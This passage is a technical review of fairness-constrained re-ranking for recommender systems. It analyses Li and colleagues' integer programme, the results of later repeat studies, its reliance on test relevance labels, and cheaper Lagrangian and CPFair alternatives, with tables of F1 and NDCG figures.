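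If ε is 0, only two rows satisfy the constraint. Giving every user a hit requires correcting both B and C, which lowers the total by 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. Removing A's hit lowers it by only 0.2. The optimal solution therefore replaces A's relevant item with an irrelevant one and leaves B and C unchanged, so UGF is zero but no user gets a relevant item.

This can happen because the objective adds up scores and doesn't count hits. Accuracy enters only through the difference between the groups, so lowering the active group's average satisfies the constraint just as well as raising the inactive group's. Group size also matters. A is the whole active group, so changing A's list moves UGF by 1, while changing B's or C's moves it by 0.5. The Amazon test data is far more imbalanced, with about 11 inactive users for every active one. Given the numbers of hidden items estimated in the previous section,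 taking one hit from an active user closes the F1 gap about as much as giving nine hits to inactive users.

### Results on the Amazon data

Li and colleagues tested the method with four base models on purchases of beauty products, groceries and health products. BiasedMF is matrix factorisation with extra terms for how generously each user rates and how well liked each item is, and PMF is a probabilistic version of matrix factorisation. The other two are NeuMF and STAMP, the latter a neural network that weighs a user's long-term tastes against recent choices. They defined the active 5% of users in three ways (number of interactions, total spending and highest price paid), which gave 36 combinations of dataset, model and definition.

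The table shows F1@10 in percent, before and after re-ranking, with users grouped by number of interactions. "Gap" is the UGF.

| Model | Beauty, gap | Beauty, all users | Grocery, gap | Grocery, all users | Health, gap | Health, all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiasedMF | 17.91 → 4.50 | 14.27 → 15.06 | 22.62 → 5.72 | 15.78 → 16.13 | 20.93 → 5.20 | 13.92 → 14.54 |
| PMF | 18.72 → 4.70 | 13.72 → 14.56 | 22.67 → 5.70 | 15.62 → 16.06 | 12.16 → 3.00 | 11.34 → 11.42 |
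| NeuMF | 18.19 → 4.50 | 12.44 → 13.81 | 23.51 → 5.82 | 14.51 → 15.48 | 21.48 → 5.40 | 12.20 → 12.96 |
| STAMP | 16.30 → 8.20 | 12.76 → 12.76 | 20.95 → 5.20 | 14.35 → 14.47 | 19.26 → 4.81 | 13.15 → 13.15 |

One entry corrects a misprint in the paper, which gives the final gap for NeuMF on the beauty data as 3.50. The paper's group averages of 17.93 and 13.43 differ by 4.50, and the overall score is consistent with those averages.

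In all 36 combinations, the gap shrank, inactive users' F1@10 rose and active users' fell. Average F1@10 over all users rose in 33 combinations and stayed the same in the other three. Overall NDCG@10 rose in every combination, although by only 0.01 of a point in some.

The results for NeuMF on groceries show how the two groups changed.

| Users grouped by | Active users | Inactive users | Gap | All users |
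|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of interactions | 36.02 → 20.81 | 12.51 → 14.99 | 23.51 → 5.82 | 14.51 → 15.48 |
| Total spending | 33.16 → 17.34 | 12.82 → 15.32 | 20.34 → 2.02 | 14.51 → 15.49 |
| Highest price paid | 22.84 → 15.76 | 13.98 → 14.76 | 8.86 → 1.00 | 14.51 → 14.82 |

Most of the narrowing of the gap came from making active users' lists worse. With users grouped by interactions, the inactive group gained 2.48 points and the active group lost 15.21, so the active group's loss accounts for 86% of the change. This is roughly one relevant item lost per active user and one gained for about every seven inactive users.

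The overall average still rose because most users are inactive. Active users make up about 8.5% of the users tested, as estimated in the previous section, so their loss lowers the overall F1@10 by 0.085 × 15.21 = 1.29 points, while the inactive users' gain raises it by 0.915 × 2.48 = 2.27 points. The net rise of 0.98 matches the reported rise from 14.51 to 15.48, apart from rounding.

By the same weights, a gain of 1.4 points for inactive users would have offset the active users' loss. For STAMP on the health data, the figure for active users fell from 30.76 to 17.55 and the figure for inactive users rose from 11.50 to 12.74, while the overall figure stayed at 13.15. So the method doesn't guarantee a higher average, and the average can stay the same even when a small group loses a lot.

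The constraint applied only to F1@10, but the NDCG@10 gap between active and inactive users also narrowed. For NeuMF on groceries, it fell from 32.21 to 10.85 points, as active users' score dropped from 68.34 to 50.02 and inactive users' score rose from 36.13 to 39.17.

### How strict the constraint was

Li and colleagues write that they set ε, the limit on the gap, to half of the base model's gap, but they evidently chose it case by case and usually made it about twice as strict. Narrowing the gap lowers the score, so the best solution should stop close to ε. Yet in 23 of the 36 combinations the final gap is between 23% and 27% of the original one, and in nine more it is below 20%. For BiasedMF on groceries, with users grouped by highest price paid, the gap fell only from 9.04 to 5.00 points, which would have broken the stated limit. The caption of the paper's opening figure gives yet another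 setting, less than a quarter of the original gap.

A looser fairness limit would have reduced active users' accuracy less, and would probably have improved inactive users' accuracy less too. When Li and colleagues tightened the limit, ε, for NeuMF on groceries, active users' accuracy fell, while inactive users' accuracy and the overall average rose.

In the three-user example, tightening ε from 0.5 to 0 lowered overall accuracy instead, because only one correction, the one in B's list, could be made with little loss in predicted score. A real dataset has thousands of inactive users, and many of them presumably have a relevant item that scores just below their tenth-ranked item, so a stricter limit leads to more corrections with little loss.

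At ε = 0, active and inactive users had almost the same F1@10, but active users had lower NDCG@10. This is probably because F1@10 has a lower ceiling for users with few hidden items. An F1@10 of 0.15 means about one hit on average for active users with three hidden items, and 0.8 to 0.9 hits for inactive users with one or two. At equal F1@10, the recommender therefore finds a much smaller share of active users' hidden items than of inactive users'.

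The same reversal occurred in two of the 36 main results. When Li and colleagues grouped users by highest price paid, NeuMF's NDCG@10 after re-ranking was 34.87 for active users and 35.34 for inactive users on the beauty data, and 38.79 and 39.00 on the grocery data. Because UGF is an absolute value, the paper lists these as gaps of 0.47 and 0.21.

### The earlier version, with a constraint on explanations

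Fu and colleagues worked with the knowledge-graph recommenders described earlier, which explain each suggestion with a path. Their integer programme has the same 0-1 table, the same objective and the same limit on the accuracy gap. It adds a limit on how much the two groups can differ in a "fairness score", which measures how varied and well balanced the paths behind a user's recommendations are:

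$$f_i=\alpha\,S_p+(1-\alpha)\,\lambda\,S_d$$

$S_d$ sums Simpson's index of diversity over the recommended items, and λ puts the two parts on the same scale. $S_p$ sums the quality of the paths, with more weight on patterns that are rare in the user's training data. The weight of a pattern is $\ln(2+a)/b$, where *a* is its share of the paths the base model retrieved and *b* is its share of the user's training paths. A pattern with both shares at 0.1 gets almost six times the weight per path of a pattern with both shares at 0.8.

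The programme selects *K* items, and a final step orders them by a weighted mix of the base-model score and the fairness score. The fairness score has weight β, which is between 0 and 1. In the main experiments, α was 0.75 and β was 0.5.

Both limits were loose because Fu and colleagues set them to the base model's gaps, so any solution that slightly reduced the gaps would satisfy them. A variant replaces the group limits with limits on the Gini index across individual users.

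The tests used four Amazon datasets (CDs, clothing, beauty products and mobile phones) and three base models. HeteroEmbed learns vectors for the items and links in the graph, PGPR uses reinforcement learning to search for paths, and KGAT is a neural network that learns how much weight to give each link. The table shows HeteroEmbed's NDCG@10 as a percentage.

| Dataset | Inactive users | Active users | Gap |
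|---|---|---|---|
| CDs | 6.53 → 7.67 | 15.84 → 16.07 | 9.32 → 8.40 |
| Clothing | 3.12 → 3.48 | 5.13 → 3.69 | 2.01 → 0.21 |
| Beauty | 6.08 → 6.45 | 11.93 → 12.23 | 5.85 → 5.78 |
| Mobile phones | 5.65 → 6.04 | 9.40 → 9.28 | 3.75 → 3.25 |

Inactive users' NDCG@10 rose in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. Active users' NDCG@10 rose in seven, fell in four and stayed the same in one. This outcome is gentler than Li and colleagues', but the gap between the two groups also shrank much less. It fell by 1% to 13% in ten combinations. In the other two, HeteroEmbed and PGPR on clothing, it fell by 90% and 83%, and active users lost accuracy.

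The paper also reports that the F1@10 gap for PGPR on CDs fell from 3.951 to 3.261. But the group averages it prints, 7.801 and 3.820, give a final gap of 3.981, so by that measure the gap grew slightly.

Fu and colleagues varied β for HeteroEmbed on the mobile phones dataset. With β at 0, the fairness score played no part in the final ordering, and inactive users' NDCG@10 was 5.658, barely above the base model's 5.645. With β at 0.5, it was 6.037. Nearly all of the improvement in NDCG therefore came from the ordering step, outside the integer programme. The selection of items did raise inactive users' F1@10, which the order doesn't affect, from 2.311 to 2.466.

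With β at 1, the base model's scores no longer affected the order. The gap between active and inactive users was 3.156 points, down from 3.750 before re-ranking, but NDCG@10 had fallen for both groups. It dropped from 9.395 to 8.373 for active users and to 5.217 for inactive users.

### The need for relevance labels

The limit on UGF contains the term $y_{ij}$, which indicates whether a candidate is an item the user actually chose. A live service doesn't have this information when it makes a recommendation, because the user hasn't chosen yet. Rahmani and colleagues point out that the method of Li and colleagues, like several others, assumes access to these relevance labels during re-ranking, which is the main objection to the published results.

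The three-user example shows why the labels can raise inactive users' accuracy. B's candidates score 0.7 and 0.6, and the base model recommends the first. The programme switches to the second only because the labels mark it as relevant. If the first were the relevant one instead, B would already have a hit, UGF would already be 0.5 and the programme would change nothing.

In the example, the rise from one hit to two comes entirely from the labels. If the scores were accurate probabilities, the base model's lists would contain 2.3 hits on average, the most possible for any set of lists, and switching B's item would lower that average to 2.2. So if the scores are a good guide to relevance, re-ranking from the scores alone should not be expected to improve overall accuracy.

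If the base model's scores replace the labels, A's estimated accuracy is 0.9, and B's and C's are 0.7 each. B and C already have their highest-scoring candidates, so re-ranking cannot raise their estimates. The only way to close the gap of 0.2 is to give A the irrelevant item. More generally, if relevance is estimated with the base model's own scores, and those scores put the active group ahead, re-ranking can close the estimated gap only by making active users' lists worse.

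The published figures support Rahmani and colleagues' reading of the method. All 36 of the final F1 gaps that Li and colleagues report are within 0.02 points of a multiple of 0.1, such as 4.50, 5.20 or 2.01. Only 20 of the 36 original gaps are that close, and chance would produce about 18. The final NDCG gaps, which the programme didn't constrain, are also that close about as often as chance would predict. The obvious explanation is that the researchers set ε to round values, such as 0.045 or 0.052, and that the solver stopped when the gap reached them. The solver could match those values so closely on the test data only if it used the test labels. With estimates from other data, the final gaps would have been scattered around the targets.

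The choice of candidates also favoured the method. Li and colleagues ranked each user's hidden items against only 100 random ones, so the candidates always included everything the user wanted, which a live service can't guarantee.

Li and colleagues describe all of their source code as public, but Rahmani and colleagues found only the re-ranking step in the repository, without the code for training and testing the base models. Boratto, Fenu and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer Fairness in Recommender Systems*, found the same. They obtained the complete code, which was in a second public repository, only after writing to Li and colleagues.

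Fu and colleagues' limit on the accuracy gap uses the same kind of formula, so checking it also requires relevance labels. They set the limit to the base model's gap, which forced fewer changes to the lists, so the labels probably affected their results less.

Results obtained with the labels still indicate what re-ranking could achieve if the service knew exactly what each user wanted. They are not an upper limit on accuracy, because the programme makes only the changes that the constraint requires. Using the labels to put every user's relevant items in the list would raise accuracy far more. The labels also weaken any comparison between base models. Rahmani and colleagues argue that such a comparison is mainly worthwhile when the re-ranker has to estimate relevance from the model's predictions, since the quality of those predictions then affects the outcome.

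A service could estimate relevance from past behaviour, as Rahmani and colleagues do with the training data in their repeat tests. These estimates are likely to be least reliable for inactive users, because their records are short.

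## What repeat studies of constrained re-ranking found

Rahmani and colleagues ran the largest repeat test of the re-ranking method, applying a rewritten re-ranking step to eight datasets and six base models. They grouped users in two ways, by activity and by how many popular items each user had chosen, which gave 96 cases. Their solver used relevance estimated from the training data, not from the hidden test items. On average, UGF fell by 41.73% and overall NDCG@10 rose by 4.446%.

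The base models included MostPop, BPR and NeuMF. PF and WMF are versions of matrix factorisation. PF allows only positive entries in its vectors, and WMF gives empty cells a small weight in training. VAECF is a neural network trained to compress a user's record and reconstruct it.

The table shows NDCG@10 before and after re-ranking on Epinions, with users grouped by activity.

| Model | Active users | Inactive users | UGF | All users |
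|---|---|---|---|---|
| MostPop | 0.0566 → 0.0374 | 0.0288 → 0.0298 | 0.0278 → 0.0077 | 0.0302 → 0.0301 |
| BPR | 0.0550 → 0.0384 | 0.0283 → 0.0312 | 0.0267 → 0.0071 | 0.0297 → 0.0316 |
| PF | 0.0751 → 0.0504 | 0.0298 → 0.0356 | 0.0453 → 0.0148 | 0.0321 → 0.0364 |
| WMF | 0.0577 → 0.0417 | 0.0217 → 0.0246 | 0.0360 → 0.0171 | 0.0235 → 0.0255 |
| NeuMF | 0.0865 → 0.0548 | 0.0429 → 0.0485 | 0.0436 → 0.0062 | 0.0451 → 0.0488 |
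| VAECF | 0.0801 → 0.0488 | 0.0425 → 0.0459 | 0.0376 → 0.0029 | 0.0444 → 0.0461 |

As in the original study, the gap narrowed mainly because active users' lists got worse. Their losses account for 81% to 95% of the change, depending on the model.

Inactive users' gains are harder to explain. A re-ranker using only the base model's scores would not be expected to find better items for them, yet their NDCG@10 rose by 19% with PF and 13% with NeuMF. The relevance estimates must therefore contain information that the scores lack, but its source is unclear because Rahmani and colleagues don't give a formula for the estimates. Their final gaps do suggest that the solver didn't have the true labels, since the reductions on Epinions range from 53% to 92%, whereas Li and colleagues' gaps were round numbers.

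MostPop recommended only ten of the 2,060 Epinions items (0.49%), so every user got the same ten, including users who had already chosen some of them. The other base models probably also recommended items that users had already chosen. These items waste places in the list. They can't count as hits because the test set contains only interactions held out from training. BPR recommended only 13 different items across all users, none of them unpopular. Its lists were hardly more personalized than MostPop's, so its results are weak evidence of how a well-tuned BPR model would perform.

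### Denser data and larger gains

UGF fell most on datasets with many interactions per user and per item, such as MovieLens and Gowalla. It fell least on the two Amazon datasets, which come from the same domain as the original study. Across the eight datasets, the average reduction in UGF correlated with the number of interactions per user at 0.72 when users were grouped by activity and 0.84 when they were grouped by popular items. For interactions per item, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.88.

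These four figures amount to roughly one finding, because the datasets rank almost identically on the two measures of density. With only eight datasets, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.72 is also wide, from about 0.03 to 0.94.

If the pattern is real, re-ranking should have worked poorly on the beauty data that Li and colleagues used, which have about nine interactions per user and 16 per item, fewer than any of the eight datasets here. Instead, the gap usually fell by about three quarters. Access to the test labels would explain that, but so might a stricter ε. Rahmani and colleagues removed the labels, but they also changed the datasets, the models and the score in the constraint (NDCG instead of F1). They didn't run the method with and without labels on the same data, so we can't tell from their study how much the labels contributed.

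The results also depended on how users were grouped. On Epinions, UGF fell by an average of 74% across the six models when users were grouped by activity, but by only 26% when the advantaged group was the 20% of users with the most popular items in their histories. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that a larger advantaged group makes the task harder. The advantaged group had 134 users when grouped by activity and 535 when grouped by item popularity, so changing one user's list moves the larger group's average only a quarter as much.

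A larger advantaged group also changes how re-ranking affects overall accuracy. Rahmani and colleagues report detailed scores for Epinions and Last.fm, covering 12 model-dataset combinations for each grouping. With activity groups, overall NDCG@10 rose in eight, stayed the same in three and fell in one. With popular-item groups, it fell in eight of the 12. When the advantaged users are 20% of the total instead of 5%, their losses weigh four times as much in the average. With VAECF on Last.fm, for example, the advantaged group lost 0.0264 and everyone else gained 0.0036, which lowered the overall score from 0.0560 to 0.0536. The average gain of 4.446% therefore depends a lot on how small the advantaged group is.

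### Why activity mattered little on Last.fm

On Last.fm, two of the six models gave inactive users better recommendations than they gave active users. PF scored 0.0378 for inactive users and 0.0259 for active users, and NeuMF scored 0.0416 for inactive users and 0.0394 for active users. The other four models favoured active users. WMF had the widest gap, scoring 0.0498 for active users and 0.0309 for inactive users.

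The gaps on Last.fm are probably small because its two user groups have records of almost the same length, unlike those on Epinions. *A Personalized Framework for Consumer and Producer Group Fairness Optimization* (2024), which uses the same eight datasets as Rahmani and colleagues, reports that no Last.fm user has 50 or more training interactions, while 47% of MovieLens users do. The dataset probably caps the length of each user's record, so the heaviest listeners would not stand out. Rahmani and colleagues instead attribute the small gaps to Last.fm users having relatively many interactions, but Last.fm ranks only fourth of the eight datasets on that measure, and Epinions, which ranks third, has large gaps.

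When Rahmani and colleagues grouped Last.fm users by their consumption of popular items, all six models favoured the advantaged group. That group averages 33 training interactions and the rest average 22, so on Last.fm this grouping separates long records from short ones better than the activity grouping does. This casts doubt on their conclusion that the grouping works in more domains because record length doesn't influence it.

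Re-ranking left the lists of PF, NeuMF and VAECF unchanged on Last.fm when users were grouped by activity. For PF and NeuMF, this is probably because the limit applied only to gaps in favour of active users. Under Li and colleagues' constraint, which uses the absolute difference, a strict enough ε would have forced a change. The Last.fm results are uncertain because the active group has only 90 users and Rahmani and colleagues report no margins of error.

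### A smaller accuracy gap, the same popularity bias

Rahmani and colleagues also checked whether narrowing the accuracy gap made recommendations less skewed towards popular items. The improvement in UGF was not significantly related to the change in Delta GAP. The correlation was 0.10 with activity groups (p = 0.49) and 0.21 with popular-item groups (p = 0.15), each over 48 runs. After re-ranking, Delta GAP still averaged 0.97 and 0.91 for the two groupings, so the recommended items were nearly twice as popular as the items in users' histories.

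The next table gives Delta GAP for the Epinions runs shown earlier and the number of places filled by unpopular items (those outside the top 20% by popularity). There are 26,770 places, ten for each user.

| Model | Fall in UGF | Delta GAP, active | Delta GAP, inactive | Places for unpopular items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MostPop | 72% | 2.55 → 2.88 | 2.05 → 2.05 | 0 → 0 |
| BPR | 73% | 2.57 → 2.92 | 2.06 → 2.17 | 0 → 0 |
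| PF | 67% | 0.84 → 0.90 | 0.61 → 0.54 | 4,601 → 4,898 |
| WMF | 53% | 0.72 → 0.74 | 0.42 → 0.40 | 1,545 → 1,435 |
| NeuMF | 86% | 1.95 → 1.92 | 1.97 → 1.89 | 237 → 239 |
| VAECF | 92% | 1.23 → 1.24 | 1.23 → 1.21 | 2,168 → 2,220 |

With NeuMF, the accuracy gap almost disappeared, but unpopular items gained only two places. With five of the six models, active users' lists became slightly more skewed towards popular items.

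These results make sense because the constraint depends on items' relevance, not their popularity. Suppose an inactive user's list has ten blockbusters she doesn't want, and the eleventh candidate is a blockbuster she does want. Swapping it in makes her recommendations more accurate and narrows the gap with active users, but her list is as skewed toward popular items as before. If the base model's candidates are nearly all popular items, any list drawn from them will be too.

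The table is better evidence than the correlations, which compare percentage changes. When Delta GAP is close to zero or negative, its percentage change means little. For BPR on Last.fm, it rose from 0.04 to 0.10 for one group, a trivial difference but an increase of about 150%. Such values add noise that could hide a real relation. Even if the percentage changes were reliable, a modest relation would still be possible, since with 48 runs the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.21 extends from about −0.08 to 0.47.

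*A Personalized Framework* supports the same conclusion with a different formula. It reports results for a re-ranker that corrects only the user side, averaged over the eight datasets. The gap between active and inactive users, relative to overall accuracy, fell by 28% with NeuMF and 10% with VAECF. The difference between popular and unpopular items' shares of the lists, measured the same way, fell by only about 1% with either model.

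### Gender and age groups

Boratto and colleagues collected 15 published methods for making recommendations fairer to users and tried to run each one on the same data. They succeeded with eight, including Li and colleagues' re-ranker. The code for some of the others was unavailable or missing important parts.

One repeat study applied the re-ranker to gender and age groups instead of activity groups, with the four base models from the original study. The datasets were MovieLens-1M and LFM 1K, a music dataset with only 268 users after cleaning. The test set was a fifth of each user's interactions, the latest ones where timestamps were available.

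The table shows the gap in NDCG between the two groups before and after re-ranking. A positive gap favours the larger group (men, or younger users) and a negative gap favours the smaller one.

| Model | MovieLens, gender | MovieLens, age | LFM 1K, gender | LFM 1K, age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiasedMF | 0.016 → 0.013 | 0.018 → 0.017 | −0.076 → −0.049 | −0.044 → −0.060 |
| NCF (NeuMF) | 0.018 → 0.015 | 0.022 → 0.019 | −0.046 → −0.023 | −0.035 → −0.048 |
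| PMF | 0.020 → 0.015 | 0.027 → 0.021 | −0.069 → −0.049 | −0.033 → −0.044 |
| STAMP | 0.013 → 0.009 | 0.005 → 0.006 | −0.024 → −0.018 | −0.030 → −0.034 |

Overall NDCG changed by at most 0.002 in all 16 cases. The gender gap shrank in every case, but by only 0.003 to 0.005 on MovieLens. The age gap on LFM 1K, which already favored older listeners, grew with all four models.

Re-ranking couldn't have widened the NDCG gap if its constraint had limited that gap on the test data, so the constraint must have limited a different score or used different data. The study is therefore a useful test of whether the method works when it can't directly optimize the reported score, and on LFM 1K it often didn't. The results call for caution because the sample is small, and before re-ranking, the LFM 1K age gap was statistically significant only for STAMP.

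Boratto and colleagues also measured whether a model's predicted scores had the same distribution in both groups, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is 0 when the distributions are identical. On MovieLens, it was 0.006 for every model after re-ranking, for both gender and age groups. Before re-ranking, it was 0.033 and 0.042 for BiasedMF. The results are probably this uniform because of the output format. If the re-ranker marks each chosen item with a 1 and everything else with a 0, and every user gets ten items, the distributions will match almost perfectly whatever the items are.

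The study can't show whether re-ranking helps inactive users, because it didn't group users by activity. The gaps before re-ranking were also much smaller than in the original study, where active users' NDCG was 1.5 to 2.0 times that of inactive users. BiasedMF's gender gap on MovieLens, for example, was about a seventh of its overall NDCG. Boratto and colleagues report that they couldn't use a larger music dataset because several of the eight methods needed too much computation.

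### Repeat tests since 2024

*A Personalized Framework* is only partly independent of the 2022 study. For seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset that it reports in detail with activity groups, the scores before re-ranking are identical to Rahmani and colleagues'. The main difference is that its re-ranker subtracts a multiple of the activity gap from the total score, whereas the 2022 re-ranker capped the gap. With the penalty, the gap on Epinions fell by only 4% to 20%, compared with 53% to 92% for the same four models in 2022. The size of the reduction depends heavily on how much weight the researchers choose to give to narrowing the gap.

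The penalty uses the signed gap between the two groups, so the re-ranker's objective keeps improving as the gap moves past zero. With VAECF on Last.fm, NDCG fell from 0.0779 to 0.0002 for the users with the most popular items and rose from 0.0499 to 0.0672 for everyone else. The gap reversed and more than doubled in size. The study's combined fairness score still counts this as a 15% improvement because it treats a lower signed gap as better.

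Those users lost nearly every hit, yet the share of unpopular items across all the lists hardly changed, from 22.1% to 21.8%. The re-ranking may have used the test data, since it is difficult to remove hits so precisely without knowing which items are hits, although the researchers write that they calculated relevance on the training data. The lists may instead have filled up with items the users had already chosen, which can't count as hits.

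In *Reproducibility Companion Paper*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) re-ran the experiments for a rival method that changes how the model is trained, with Li and colleagues' re-ranker as one of the baselines. They used four base models and three datasets, and ranked each hidden item against 99 unseen ones. After re-ranking, active users' NDCG fell in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, and inactive users' rose in nine. The reported gaps between the two groups don't equal the differences between their average scores. Calculated from those averages, the gap grew for VAECF on MovieLens.

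This test did use activity groups, but the researchers had proposed the rival method and had little reason to tune the re-ranker well. Ranking against 99 items also has the same drawbacks as the original study's sampling. In the three cases where inactive users didn't gain, active users still lost. *Intra- and Inter-group Optimal Transport for User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2024), by some of the same researchers, addresses this problem with a metric meant to expose models that serve both groups badly.

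Other repeat studies have examined different methods or different kinds of fairness. In *Fair Augmentation for Graph Collaborative Filtering*, Boratto, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) repeated a method that adds invented interactions to the data a trained graph neural network uses to make recommendations. An algorithm picks the additions that best narrow the NDCG gap on a validation set, which is kept separate from both the training and test data. A service could do the same with its most recent records, so the method avoids the main objection to using relevance labels.

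In repeat tests with gender and age groups on five datasets, constrained re-ranking worked consistently for accurate models and large datasets. But four of the five datasets exclude users with fewer than 20 interactions, so the results provide little evidence about inactive users.

In the master's thesis *A Reproducibility Study on Recommender Systems and Fairness Aware Models*, Nehzati (2026) re-ran CPFair, which re-ranks for users and items together, without the part that concerns users, so the results cover only how much exposure unpopular items get. On data from the games platform Steam, with BPR as the base model, CPFair gave unpopular items a larger share of the lists, and NDCG fell by 5% to 8%, depending on list length.

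## Cheaper re-ranking, and re-ranking for users and items together

Constrained re-ranking leaves the base model unchanged, so the only extra computation is choosing every user's list. The grocery data that Li and colleagues used has 14,681 users. With 100 candidate items per user, the integer programme has about 1.5 million yes-or-no variables, and with the full catalogue of 8,713 items it would have 128 million.

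Only the limit on UGF ties the users' lists together. Without it, the task would be 14,681 separate sorts.

Researchers seldom publish running times for this method, so the evidence about how much computation it needs is mostly indirect. Li and colleagues relied on a commercial solver's fast heuristics and scored only 100 unseen items per user for efficiency. *A Personalized Framework for Consumer and Producer Group Fairness Optimization* reports deliberately using small datasets to save computation, the largest with 2,677 users. At 100 items per user, a service with ten million users would have a billion variables, and it would have to solve the problem again whenever the scores changed.

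The optimization problems in the published experiments were probably easier to solve than the number of variables suggests, because the solver had the relevance labels. Irrelevant items have no effect on the F1 gap, so the best solution always uses the ones with the highest scores. The solver only has to decide which hidden items to include, and the grocery test set has about 15,000 of them. A service that has to estimate relevance can't simplify the problem this way, because every candidate has some estimated relevance.

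### A price on the gap

Lagrangian relaxation, a standard technique, removes the link between users. The following derivation applies it to Li and colleagues' problem and isn't in their paper.

If user *i* has $h_i$ relevant items, each hit raises the average F1 of the user's group by a fixed amount,

$$w_i=\frac{2}{(K+h_i)\,n_g}$$

where $n_g$ is the number of users in the group. The gap *D* is the active group's average minus the inactive group's. Instead of limiting *D* to ε, the service can subtract a charge of μ for each unit of the gap:

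$$\max_W\ \sum_{i,j} S_{ij}W_{ij}-\mu\,D(W)$$

Since *D* is a weighted sum of hits, the charge can go into the scores of individual items. With $y_{ij}$ equal to 1 for a relevant item and 0 otherwise, the adjusted scores are

$$\text{active: } S_{ij}-\mu\,w_i\,y_{ij}\qquad\qquad \text{inactive: } S_{ij}+\mu\,w_i\,y_{ij}$$

For a given μ, none of these scores depends on another user's list, so each user's best list is the *K* candidates with the highest adjusted scores. Finding them takes one sort per user.

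The service still has to find the right μ. Raising μ can never widen the gap *D*, so the service can try a value, check the gap, and halve the range of possible values each time. Thirty rounds on the grocery data would mean adjusting about 44 million scores, which should take an ordinary computer seconds. If the inactive group ended up too far ahead, μ would have to be negative.

The service is no longer guaranteed the best solution. In the earlier example with three users, the relevant item of A, the active user, scores 0.9 − μ against 0.7 for the irrelevant one, so A loses the hit once μ passes 0.2. B's relevant item scores 0.6 + μ/2 against 0.7, so B gains a hit at the same point. Both lists therefore change just above 0.2, and *D* falls from 1 to −0.5. This is allowed when ε is 0.5, but the total score is 2.0, whereas the integer programme would change only B's list, for a total of 2.2.

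The loss in total score is at most $\mu(\varepsilon-D)$, which here is 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.2 and equals the actual loss. In real data, scores rarely tie, so users' lists change one at a time as $\mu$ rises. A single hit for an active grocery user moves the gap by only about 0.0002, so *D* can come very close to ε and the loss would be negligible.

Re-ranking under a limit on NDCG can also be done separately for each user, but one sort is no longer enough because an item's credit depends on its place in the list. Instead, the service can go through each user's candidates in order of base-model score and keep track of how many it has chosen so far. With 100 candidates and ten places, this takes about a thousand small steps per user for each penalty weight.

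The active group is much smaller, so $w_i$ is much larger for its members. For any given multiplier, the penalty on an active user's relevant item is therefore far greater than the bonus on an inactive user's.

### Serving users who arrive later

An integer programme solved overnight produces no list for a user who signs up the next morning. With a stored multiplier μ, the service can make that list using only the user's scores and group. If the service recalculated μ daily, the gap would stay near ε as long as new users resembled those used to calculate it.

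Re-ranking with a stored price still needs relevance labels. As with the integer programme, if the service estimates relevance from the base model's scores alone, re-ranking can narrow the gap only by making active users' lists worse. It can help inactive users only if the service has information about their tastes that the base model lacks.

The score adjustment also changes abruptly between the groups. A user just below the top 5% by activity gets a bonus on relevant items, and one more purchase could turn that bonus into a much larger penalty. An adjustment that changed gradually with activity would avoid this, but it would no longer correspond to a constraint on two groups.

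### CPFair

Naghiaei, Rahmani and Deldjoo (2022), in *CPFair*, use a fixed price for the gap between users and add another for the gap between items. Their objective is

$$\max_W\ \sum_{i,j} S_{ij}W_{ij}-\lambda_1\,\mathrm{DCF}-\lambda_2\,\mathrm{DPF},\qquad \sum_j W_{ij}=K$$

DCF is the accuracy gap between the most active 5% of users and everyone else. DPF is the exposure gap between the most popular 20% of items and the rest. In the paper's results, this is the difference between the two groups' shares of all recommended places, so DPF is zero when each group fills half the places, even though there are four times as many unpopular items. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ lie between 0 and 1, and setting both to zero returns the base model's lists.

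Neither gap has a limit, so users' lists no longer depend on one another. For each user and candidate, the greedy algorithm adds two terms to the candidate's score. The first is λ₁ times an accuracy term, which is positive for inactive users and negative for active ones. The second is λ₂ times an exposure term, which is positive for unpopular items and negative for popular ones. The algorithm then sorts each user's candidates and keeps the top *K*. The number of steps is proportional to the number of users times the number of candidates, which would be about 1.5 million for the grocery data.

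Naghiaei and colleagues classify the problem as NP-hard before reducing it to this sort. Li and colleagues' version is NP-hard because of the shared limit, which CPFair drops. The greedy solution is optimal only if the accuracy term is a plain sum over items, and the NDCG used in the experiments isn't. The printed algorithm also gives active and inactive users equal weight, whereas a difference between group averages would give each active user 19 times the weight of an inactive one. The two weightings agree only if the accuracy term already includes the division by group size.

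The researchers tested four versions (no correction, users only, items only, and both) on the eight datasets and four of the base models from Rahmani and colleagues' study. They calculated the accuracy term from the training data and tuned λ₁ and λ₂ for each dataset and model. The table shows inactive users' NDCG@10, followed by the share of recommendation slots filled by unpopular items.

| Data and model | No correction | Users only | Items only | Both | Unpopular items' share, before → after both |
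|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epinions, PF | 0.0298 | 0.0316 | 0.0280 | 0.0290 | 17.2% → 38.9% |
| Epinions, WMF | 0.0217 | 0.0219 | 0.0215 | 0.0217 | 5.8% → 6.8% |
| Epinions, NeuMF | 0.0427 | 0.0440 | 0.0427 | 0.0439 | 0.9% → 1.5% |
| Epinions, VAECF | 0.0425 | 0.0428 | 0.0420 | 0.0423 | 8.1% → 10.6% |
| Gowalla, PF | 0.0587 | 0.0664 | 0.0564 | 0.0620 | 29.7% → 51.2% |
| Gowalla, WMF | 0.0327 | 0.0348 | 0.0308 | 0.0327 | 42.3% → 53.0% |
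| Gowalla, NeuMF | 0.0537 | 0.0568 | 0.0526 | 0.0566 | 7.6% → 11.3% |
| Gowalla, VAECF | 0.0592 | 0.0607 | 0.0582 | 0.0605 | 28.9% → 30.8% |

Correcting only for users helped inactive users in all eight cases, usually by a little. Correcting only for items hurt them in seven. With both corrections, inactive users gained in four cases, lost in two and stayed the same in two, while active users lost accuracy in all eight. Overall accuracy rose in four cases and fell in the other four, by at most 2.5%.

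Promoting unpopular items therefore makes recommendations worse for inactive users, and the user-side correction doesn't always make up for it. Naghiaei and colleagues suggest that many unpopular items have too few interactions for the model to learn who would like them. They also found that λ₁ had little effect on which items got exposure, which fits the earlier finding that narrowing the accuracy gap leaves popularity bias almost unchanged.

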